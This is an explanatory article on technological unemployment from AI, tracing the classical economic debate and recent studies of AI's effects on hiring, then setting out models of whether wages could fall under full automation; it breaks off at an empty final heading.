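# Technological unemployment from AI

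## How machines remove and create work

Technological unemployment arises when labor-saving technology spreads faster than people find new uses for labor. The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularized the term in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), though economists had already argued for more than a century about whether machines could put people out of work for good. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the argument because it can do office and professional work that earlier machines did not do.

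Discussions of technological unemployment often conflate several different events. A job consists of multiple tasks, and an AI system may take over one of them while the worker keeps the job and spends the time on something else. A worker may lose a job and soon find another at the same pay. In a much larger change, human labor in general may lose its market value, and people whose labor nobody needs may then lose influence over the institutions that govern them.

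Cyclical unemployment comes from a fall in spending, whereas technological unemployment comes from employers finding a cheaper way to do the work. In a recession, households and firms spend less, so employers sell less and lay people off. Most of those jobs come back when spending recovers. When a machine has taken over the work, higher spending does not bring the old job back, and the worker needs a new one. The unemployment rate does not distinguish between the two.

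The unemployment rate also doesn't measure falls in wages. A typist who loses a job to software and takes worse-paid work in a shop counts as employed. The labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, can move independently of both unemployment and wages. If national income rises from 100 to 150 while total pay rises from 60 to 75, workers earn a quarter more, but the labor share drops from 60% to 50%. In the United States, the labor share has declined 10% since the early 2000s, according to a research summary from MIT.

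### The classical dispute

Most economists of the early nineteenth century believed that machinery would create new work for the people it displaced. Karl Marx later called this the theory of compensation. A machine lowers the cost of a product, competition lowers its price, and buyers have money left over for other goods. Employers also look for another profitable use for the capital that used to pay the displaced workers, and whoever invests it has to hire somebody. The Scottish economist John Ramsay McCulloch wrote in 1830 that machinery sometimes forces workmen to change their employment but most commonly increases the demand for labor.

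In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, David Ricardo described his earlier view that workers displaced by machines would find work elsewhere. Suppose new machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, while demand for stockings only doubles. Some workers must leave the trade, but Ricardo had assumed that their employers' capital would move into another product and employ as much labor as before. He withdrew that conclusion in 1821 in "On Machinery," a chapter he added to the book's third edition.

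Ricardo used an arithmetical example to show how machinery can hurt workers. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and equipment and £13,000 for wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, so his profit is £2,000. One year he has half the workers build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so his capital and profit are unchanged. But after he consumes his £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 to pay wages the following year, down from £13,000, and his demand for labor falls by more than half. Ricardo concluded that the workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error."

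Ricardo qualified this result. His example assumes a sudden invention, whereas real machines are introduced gradually and mostly absorb new savings. Cheaper goods also make saving easier, and the new savings would in time employ people again. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Economists later abandoned the idea that wages come from a fund set aside in advance, so the numbers in his example matter little today. His point that a machine can be profitable for its owner and still reduce the demand for labor has lasted.

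In *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital* (1867), Marx disputed the claim that the capital that once employed displaced workers would rehire them. In his example, a carpet manufacturer employs 100 people at £30 a year each, dismisses 50 of them, and spends the £1,500 saved on machines. That money is now tied up in the machines and can't be used to hire anyone. Even if the machines cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would employ about 16 of the 50. The dismissed workers also stop buying things, which threatens jobs in the trades that supplied them. If they do find work, new investment has to pay for it, and their skills are worth little outside their old trade.

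Marx conceded that machines can also create work. Machine-made goods sell in far larger quantities, so employment can grow in the industries that supply the raw material or process the product further. Cheap machine-spun yarn drew people into hand weaving until there were 800,000 weavers, whom the power loom then ruined. Marx also counted 94,145 people working in the new industries of gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways in England and Wales in 1861, compared with more than 1.2 million in domestic service. He took this as proof that new industries hardly mattered. But these industries were still young, and the long-run question is how much work of that kind accumulates over several generations.

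### Keynes's forecast

Keynes wrote at the start of the Depression and told his readers to look past it. Technological unemployment was a "temporary phase of maladjustment," he thought, a sign that mankind was on the way to solving its economic problem. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, provided there were no great wars and no great growth in population. People would still want some work to do, and they could share out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. (What they would do with the rest of their time worried him more.)

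Keynes was right about how much incomes would rise but wrong about how far working hours would fall. A commentary in Project Syndicate (2014) judged that the developed countries were by then about as rich as he had expected, yet people in work still averaged about 40 hours a week, and hours had not fallen since the early 1980s. Keynes's essay contains one possible explanation. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative ones, which they satisfy by rising above their neighbors, and he allowed that the relative needs might have no limit. If so, people who grow richer may go on working to keep up with their neighbors, and their spending goes on creating work for others.

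His 1930 diagnosis is harder to assess. He blamed unemployment on rapid technical change, but also on a cyclical cause, the banking system keeping interest rates too high. The later recovery of employment therefore does not show how much of the unemployment had been technological.

### The automation debate of the 1960s

The same confusion of causes came back in the United States a generation later. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation," its word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that such systems could produce almost without limit and with less and less human labor, but that most people could buy goods only because they had jobs. If this "income-through-jobs link" stayed in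 place while machines took the jobs, it warned, the country would have plenty of goods and a permanent class of people unable to pay for them.

The signatories noted that official unemployment had been at or above 5.5% throughout the decade, and estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official number. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had supplied only about 200,000 through its own efforts. They wrote that if cybernation spread through the service industries, as many experts expected, the private sector would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

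In August 1964, at Johnson's request, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther. Unemployment fell from about 5.0% that month to 3.8% in February 1966, when the commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, according to *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) on the economics blog Conversable Economist. In a personal introduction to the report, the commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, credited the fall to the tax cuts and other fiscal measures of 1964, and he expected the war in Vietnam to lower the rate further.

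A review of the report in The New York Review of Books sets out the reasoning behind this answer. Better technology raises the output that a fully employed workforce can produce. If total spending does not rise in step, businesses cannot sell all of that output and some workers cannot find jobs. Technology then contributes to the unemployment, but the cure is more spending, which the government can supply. The events of 1964 to 1966 fit this account well, because a tax cut should have done little for the unemployed if machines had made them unemployable.

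The commission acknowledged that displacement could do harm. It recommended that the government act as "employer of last resort" for people who could not find work, and that it guarantee families a minimum income. Bowen pointed to coal mining, where employment fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and to the poverty that followed in Appalachia. The fall in unemployment is evidence only about the automation of the 1960s, which left many tasks that only people could do, so extra spending led to extra hiring.

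### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, gave the old dispute a form that economists can measure. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm assigns either to labor or to capital. Technology can then change the demand for labor in three ways:

- The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labor when machines take over tasks that people did. It always lowers the labor share.
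- The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labor when automation lowers costs and output grows. The extra hiring may be in the same industry or in another where customers spend what they have saved.
- The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labor when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. It always raises the labor share.

Total pay equals the value of output multiplied by the labor share, so the first two effects work in opposite directions. If automation cuts the labor share from 60% to 54%, output has to grow by 11% before workers as a group earn what they did before. A machine that is much better than the workers it replaces may easily raise output that much. The danger is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, in which a machine is just cheap enough to replace a worker but hardly better at the task. It displaces as many people as a much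 better machine would but barely lowers costs, so output grows little and employers do little new hiring. They interpret industry data as showing that US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before 2019 because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity growth slowed.

In a hypothetical office, 100 clerks process 10,000 files a week, and AI takes over tasks that filled 40% of their working time. Each file now needs 60% of the clerk time it used to, so each clerk can handle 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as many. If the number of files stays the same, 60 clerks can do all the work. All 100 keep their jobs only if demand rises by 67%, to about 16,700 files a week.

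Whether it does depends on how far the price falls and how strongly customers respond. Economists measure the response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose wages are the office's only cost, the AI is nearly free, and competition forces the office to pass the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls by 40%, and employment stays the same if the elasticity is 1, rises if it is higher, and falls if it is lower.

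| Hypothetical case | Elasticity | Price per file | Files per week | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | $100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Bookkeeping, AI nearly free | 1.5 | $60 | 21,500 | 129 |
| Insurance claims, AI nearly free | 0.3 | $60 | 11,700 | 70 |
| Bookkeeping, costly AI | 1.5 | $95 | 10,800 | 65 |

In the first bookkeeping case, many small firms that used to keep their own accounts start to pay for the service, and the office hires 29 more clerks. The number of insurance claims depends mainly on how many accidents people have, so cheaper processing brings in only a few extra files, and 30 clerks lose their jobs. Ricardo's stocking trade follows the same pattern. The last row shows so-so automation. Customers respond to price as strongly as in the first bookkeeping case, but the AI costs nearly as much as the clerk time it replaces, so the price hardly falls and 35 clerks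 lose their jobs.

The office could instead keep all 100 clerks on the old volume of files and cut the 40-hour week to 24 hours. Keynes expected shorter hours, but employers have seldom chosen them. The example also shows why exposure estimates, which gauge how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, cannot predict job losses by themselves. They bear on the 40% cut in labor per file, but not on how demand responds.

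### Where new work has come from

The 30 claims clerks still need new jobs. Some may find existing kinds of work in industries where policyholders spend the money they save. Over the long run, displaced workers have also depended heavily on new kinds of work.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues measured the growth of new kinds of work with the index that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. The bureau adds a title when enough people report it. It added "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. By comparing successive editions, Autor and colleagues estimated that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work.

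The 60% estimate is approximate because the bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if half the titles in an occupation are new, half its workers hold new ones. They checked this method against the full records of the 1940 census and found that the number of workers in new titles rose less than one for one with the share of new titles, which suggests that 60% may be too high. Many new titles are also specialized versions of old trades, such as the electrician who installs solar panels.

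*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, counts individual workers using confidential census records of what each person wrote. About 18% of workers in 2011–2023 did kinds of work introduced since 1970, and about 7% of workers in 1950 did kinds introduced since 1930, according to MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026). These shares don't contradict the 60% figure, because they cover shorter periods, and they give a better sense of the pace of change. New work pays more than comparable old work until the skill becomes common. It goes disproportionately to young and educated people, so a displaced 55-year-old claims clerk is less likely to get it.

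The 2024 study also undercuts the idea that automation itself creates enough work to make up for the jobs it removes. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations, and separated inventions that replace a worker's tasks from those that improve or extend what the occupation produces. Inventions that improved or extended output led to new job titles and higher employment. Those that replaced tasks reduced employment in the affected occupations and did not lead to new titles there. Since 1980, the losses from automation appear to have grown while the gains from the other inventions have not, though the researchers say their measures are too rough to settle this. New work has also shifted from middle-paid factory and clerical jobs before 1980 to highly paid professions and, for people without a college education, mostly low-paid services.

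This evidence cannot show that new tasks will always go to people. The census index lists only work that people do, so it leaves out new tasks that firms give to machines from the start. Autor and colleagues say they could not measure such tasks. For most of the years they studied, a new task went to a person because no machine could do it. If machines could learn new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people do, that reason would disappear, and the reinstatement effect would weaken no matter how many new tasks appeared. Autor was asked in 2026 where the new work will come from, and said that "we know little about it."

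## What AI has done to employment so far

As the office example showed, an occupation with high exposure to AI can lose jobs or gain them. The best-known exposure estimate predates chatbots and comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702. They estimated only which jobs machines could technically take over, perhaps within a decade or two, but many readers took the result as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne also rated whole occupations, although people with the same job title often do different things. When Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) started from the tasks that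 individual workers reported, they put only 9% of jobs in 21 rich countries at high risk.

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues applied the task approach to language models. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. About 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half, though a task that takes half as long still requires a worker.

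### From exposed tasks to output

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu used exposure to estimate how much AI would add to the economy in ten years. He took the finding that about 20% of tasks are exposed and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saves about 27% of the labor cost of a task. Labor makes up a little over half of a task's total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Fast Company Middle East reported that Acemoglu considers even that generous. According to MIT Sloan, he expects GDP to be about 1% higher once the extra investment that AI would bring is included.

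Critics accept Acemoglu's multiplication but dispute its inputs. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his estimate with a much higher one from the AI company Anthropic, and attributes the entire gap to different estimates of how much time AI saves on each task. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Acemoglu more for omitting factors such as new tasks and faster scientific research.

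Acemoglu's inputs have become less reliable as AI has progressed. The experiments behind the 27% figure tested early language models on short tasks, whereas newer systems can complete multi-step engineering tasks on their own. If firms found it profitable to automate 80% of the exposed tasks and saved half the labor cost on each, the same formula would give a gain of about 4.3%, more than six times his figure, even if no further tasks became exposed. Economists still have to look at employment records to learn what happens to jobs, because they can't infer that from a bigger gain in output.

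### Young workers in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyzed payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

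Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for young workers arose because employers hired fewer of them. Separations, which include resignations and layoffs, became rarer in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and base pay hardly responded.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to test whether AI was replacing people or helping them. The index matches conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to a standard list of occupational tasks and sorts them by how people use the model. Conversations count as automation when the user hands over a whole task, and as complementary use, which Anthropic calls "augmentation," when the user works through the task with Claude or asks it to explain something. In occupations where the automation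 share was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Complementary use had no such association in that age group, and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. However, the index covers only people who use Claude, and someone who hands it a whole task may well keep their job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their own results count against a simple reading:

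- Exposed occupations were already on a different path. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth, measured against the least exposed, rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The end of the pandemic boom can explain 13 of those points but not the other 17.
- Exposed jobs tend to need a degree. Once the researchers control for education, the fall in the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' skills, the smaller number is the better one. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn in college, the control removes part of AI's own effect.
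- ADP's clients are not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

Higher interest rates look like a weaker explanation, because the estimate barely changes after controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to them. The pattern is real in a large group of firms, but how large it is across the whole economy and how much of it is due to AI remain uncertain.

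### A natural experiment in software

Studies of firms that buy AI have a different problem, because those firms were not typical to begin with. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers that went on sale to companies in January 2023. Firms that later bought it had hired faster than others in the technology boom of 2021, and their hiring had already slowed more sharply in 2022. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore makes Copilot appear to reduce hiring but increase total staff.

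Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem with the strongest causal design in the field so far. All 5,414 firms in their sample already used GitHub to manage their code, and their contract review dates were set before Copilot went on sale. A large company needs lawyers, security staff and budget holders to approve new software, and a contract review brings these people together anyway. A firm with a review in early 2023 was therefore likely to adopt Copilot sooner than a similar firm with a later review, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

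A year after the review, reviewed firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot and hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than firms still waiting for their review. The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the drop among those firms must have been much larger than the average. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut those firms' quarterly technical hiring by 29%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not detectably change. Departures did not rise, and total technical staff barely changed because a year's hiring is small compared with the existing workforce.

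The 7.6% estimate is statistically significant, but the 29% estimate is much less precise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. Budget cycles and general hiring freezes are unlikely explanations for these results, because contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

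Even so, Raymond and Dillon attribute to Copilot only between 10% and 51% of the slump in technical hiring from 2022 to 2024. They reach the high figure by assuming that every firm with Copilot reacted as strongly as those that adopted it because of a review.

Their result seems to clash with studies of individual workers, in which beginners gained most from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and novices 34% more. In three field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and that less experienced developers gained more.

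If a senior engineer with Copilot can write the routine code that used to go to a junior, the firm may need fewer juniors even though each of them would now produce more. Junior programming jobs consist largely of well-defined coding tasks that a manager can specify and check. Experienced engineers also design systems and coordinate with other teams, so AI takes over a smaller part of their work. Raymond and Dillon found that firms became choosier about experienced engineers too, and those they hired had been out of college about 1.3 years longer. Firms that stop training juniors may eventually run short of senior engineers, and could then start hiring beginners again.

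### Two answers from Denmark

Denmark has unusually good employment records, and two teams have used them to reach different conclusions. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked their answers to monthly data on pay and hours. Any effect of chatbots on earnings or hours by the end of 2024 was at most 2%, even among daily users. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Young people's employment fell in several of these occupations, but no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in others.

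*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, examined firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, these firms employed 11% fewer people than their earlier growth would have implied, relative to firms without AI. The whole shortfall came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 staff. Wages did not change.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
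|---|---|---|
| Data end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Adopters | Workplaces that encourage chatbot use | Firms that first used AI in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Workplaces that do not encourage it | Firms that report no AI use |
| Employment at adopters | No change above 2% | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |

The extra year of data explains only part of the disagreement. The central bank's shortfall was already about 6% after two years. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose records end at roughly that point, rule out any shortfall above 2%.

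The choice of comparison group probably matters more. In Danish workplaces that took no steps to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had still used one at work, so Humlum and Vestergaard are comparing heavier use with lighter use. That would shrink any effect of AI they measure. Their sample also includes many teachers, most of whom work for public employers, which have little in common with a small private firm.

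The central bank's method could err in the opposite direction. Bonin and colleagues project each firm's growth in 2021 and 2022, which were years of recovery from the pandemic, forward for three years. If fast-growing firms were more likely to adopt AI and would have slowed down anyway, the method counts the slowdown as a shortfall. Raymond and Dillon found this pattern among the firms that bought Copilot. The size of the estimate also depends on technical choices. In an earlier version, *Prompting Change* (2026) by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, the shortfall after two years was about 8%, and about 14% when they reweighted the comparison firms to resemble the adopters more closely.

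Adopters' employment fell 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below it in others. This difference points toward AI, because there is no obvious reason an ordinary slowdown would hit exposed occupations harder. The central bank's economists make no causal claim, and their study is better evidence that small adopters have cut back on hiring for exposed jobs than of how much of the cutback AI caused. Large adopters in Denmark kept their total staff on trend but also moved jobs out of exposed occupations, similar to what Raymond and Dillon found at multinational firms averaging about 8,000 employees.

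### Company announcements

Companies' own statements attract more attention than any of these studies but are much weaker evidence. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's staff shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed much of the reduction to AI.

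But Klarna had laid off about a tenth of its employees in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and much of the later reduction came from not replacing people who quit. It was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to look like a pioneer in AI. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna started recruiting human agents again, although it kept the assistant. The figure of 700 agents measured how many chats the software handled, and nobody outside the company could tell how many people Klarna would have employed without the software.

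Layoff announcements can overstate or understate AI's effect on employment. A firm that overhired in 2021 may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs, as the venture capitalist and AI investor Marc Andreessen has argued. But a firm that advertises fewer junior jobs has no layoffs to announce, and the better studies have found that reduced hiring is the main effect.

### The labor market as a whole

So far these effects have not shown up in overall unemployment, which was 4.0% in the United States in November 2026. Recent graduates should be among the first to suffer when firms stop hiring beginners. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the unemployment rate of 22–25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. The rate was not unusually high for the season, and it had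 not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. They also found no significant increase when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one, which added almost two percentage points to the rate.

This null result is compatible with the payroll study. In the ADP sample, declines in exposed occupations lowered total employment of 22–25-year-olds by about 6 points, but growth in other occupations offset most of that, and the total fell by only 2%. The government survey that Fairlie and Wu used also has a small sample of recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate effect.

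European studies have also found little change in employment. Kostøl (2026) reports in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* that Norwegian employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by 0.1% between October 2022 and February 2026, compared with 0.3% in the least exposed. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements study of European firms, found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4% and did not change employment in the short term.

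Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a far more drastic prediction in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, nothing on that scale has happened. Even in the ADP sample, young workers' employment in exposed occupations is down by only 11%. Unemployment would have to rise by another six percentage points, or roughly 10 million people, to reach 10%. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

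However, Amodei's prediction runs until May 2030, and the best evidence against it is already old. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end in 2024, and Raymond and Dillon's end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code that a programmer had begun. The gap in the payroll data is still widening. If unemployment does reach 10%, a recession could also be the cause, and economists would need natural experiments like the one with contract reviews to separate its effect from AI's.

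## Whether human work keeps its value if AI can do all of it

The studies of payrolls and hiring cover AI that does part of some jobs, so they can't settle what would happen under full automation, when machines can do every economically valuable task without human help. Economists often call AI with that ability artificial general intelligence (AGI). The fear is economic obsolescence, in which most people's labor would sell for too little to live on, or for nothing.

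### Humans as horses

The best-known argument for this outcome compares people with horses. It has three premises:

1. Machines will come to do everything that people sell as labor.
2. They will do it more cheaply.
3. Nothing will hold the wage above the cost of living.

The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses in 1983. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced the stagecoach. Railroads also created work for horses, which hauled goods and passengers to and from the stations. Then cars and tractors arrived, and by 1960 only three million horses were left. Someone in 1900 could have wrongly concluded from the previous sixty years that machines would keep increasing the demand for horses.

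Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede that unlimited human wants do not guarantee jobs. Demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900, but horses now meet almost none of it. Their main reply is that only other people can meet some wants. Spectators want human athletes, and regulars go to a bar partly for the company. They also expected people to remain better than machines at dexterity, common sense and new ideas for at least a decade. That decade is over, and AI progress has weakened this argument. Finally, they point out that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Those powers may protect people's incomes, but they do not by themselves make anyone's labor worth more.

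The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains in *Human Compatible* (2019) how automation can first create jobs in a trade and later destroy them. He imagines house painters whose brushes get wider over time. With a brush one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of years of labor, so nobody hires a painter. With a brush ten centimeters wide, most homeowners can afford the job and thousands of painters find work. Once one person can run a hundred painting robots, every house that needs paint gets it and very few painters are left. In the terms of the earlier office example, demand is elastic while the service is expensive, but becomes inelastic once everyone has enough of it.

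Russell's example concerns a single trade, and displaced painters can look for work elsewhere. It applies to all work only if automation advances far enough to reduce employment in every trade, including new ones. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* also warns against assuming that employment falls in proportion to automation. Steady employment today is therefore weak evidence about full automation in either direction.

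### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists answer the horse argument with the principle of comparative advantage, which also goes back to Ricardo. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can check 100 contracts or handle 20 customer calls, while a person can check one contract or handle two calls. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to handle one call, it could check five contracts, while the person could check only half a contract in the time they take to handle one. If the person spends an hour handling two calls, the AI has six more minutes for contracts and can check ten. The person would have checked only one in that hour, so both sides can gain from the trade.

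An employer would pay no more for the person's hour than those six minutes of the AI system's time cost. If the system rents for $50 an hour, the person can earn up to $5 an hour. If the rent drops to $1, the limit is ten cents. The person's comparative advantage in calls is the same in both cases, so it determines who should do which task, but not whether the wage buys enough food.

Cheap AI would also make many goods cheaper, so the effect on workers depends on whether the cost of living falls as fast as the wage. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that it may not, because some inputs are scarce and investment cannot produce more of them. He uses a standard production function, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, where Y is output, A is technology, L is labor, K is capital, W is land, and the exponents sum to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that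 one more worker adds, which here is a·Y/L. AGI that can replace any worker acts as a huge increase in L.

For example, if land's exponent is 0.1 and labor and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, output grows only about 500-fold, so the wage halves unless technology doubles productivity. Barnett thinks technology could keep wages from falling for many years, since AGI would also speed up research, but he doubts it could do so forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

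Barnett also explains why AI would remove the old floor under wages. In a purely human economy, a wage below subsistence eventually shrinks the workforce, and the shortage of workers pushes pay back up. AI workers need only energy and hardware, which may cost less than keeping a person alive, so they would keep working at wages too low for people to live on. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

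Defenders of human labor reply that horses were a special case because engines beat horses by a similar margin at nearly everything horses did. AI might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists, and such uneven abilities leave more room for specialization. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology, as farmers did with tractors.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a model in which uneven abilities protect people for a while. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Because a firm's weaker skill holds it back, each specialist alone has a competence of 1.8, while a balanced team reaches 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would beat either specialist alone but still lose to the team, if it coordinated no better than people do. An AI that scored 6 at both would beat the team, even though each specialist would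 still be better at their own specialty. Firms can copy such an AI for the price of the computing capacity needed to run it, and the extra pay that scarce expertise used to earn disappears.

Horses could find their own way home and work among growing crops, which early tractors could not do, so farmers kept horses for those jobs until better tractors arrived. Imperfect substitution can therefore delay a collapse in wages, and technology that makes people more productive can offset it, but neither guarantees that wages stay above any particular level. The disagreement is about how cheap and how general AI will become.

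### A ceiling on wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) extends the task framework to an economy with AGI. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can replicate any kind of work, including physical work done through robots, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing food and energy or doing science. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

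As compute grows, people can go on doing bottleneck work, but AI will come to do it too. Comparative advantage might suggest instead that people would keep some of that work to themselves while AI specialized in the rest. But suppose people did all the farming and machines did everything else. As compute grew, the output of everything else would multiply, while a fixed number of farmers went on producing the same amount of food. Food would become more and more expensive until it paid to put compute into farming too. The same pressure applies to every bottleneck.

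Once AI can do all human work, a farmer's wage in Restrepo's formula equals the price of compute times the amount of compute needed to do the farmer's work. In supplementary work, the cost of the compute that could replace a worker is the most that worker can earn. If a hotel receptionist cost more than that, the hotel would buy the compute instead.

Suppose that a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If replicating a worker takes 10¹⁶, an employer needs ten chips, which caps the worker's wage at $20 an hour. If it takes 10¹⁸, the employer needs a thousand chips and the cap is $2,000 an hour.

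The ceiling falls as AI needs less compute, and would be 20 cents at 10¹⁴ operations a second. Estimates of the brain's computing power may be much higher than what AI needs for many jobs, because a machine doesn't have to work the way a brain does. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that a computer does simple arithmetic in one operation, while a brain probably needs the equivalent of billions. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling at some level above zero, but his model doesn't ensure that this level is high enough to keep wages above the cost of living.

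While computing remains expensive, employers will keep people on even for tasks that AI can do. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo, cites an estimate that human labor would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks that computer vision could already perform, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Restrepo also finds that the labor share falls toward zero, because output grows with compute while wages stay under their ceiling. This could take a long time. He puts the computing capacity of today's economy at about 10²¹ operations a second. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁶ each would total 8 × 10²⁵, so machine capacity would have to double about 16 times to match them. Even then, under his formula, labor could still receive up to half of all income.

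### Are average wages really higher?

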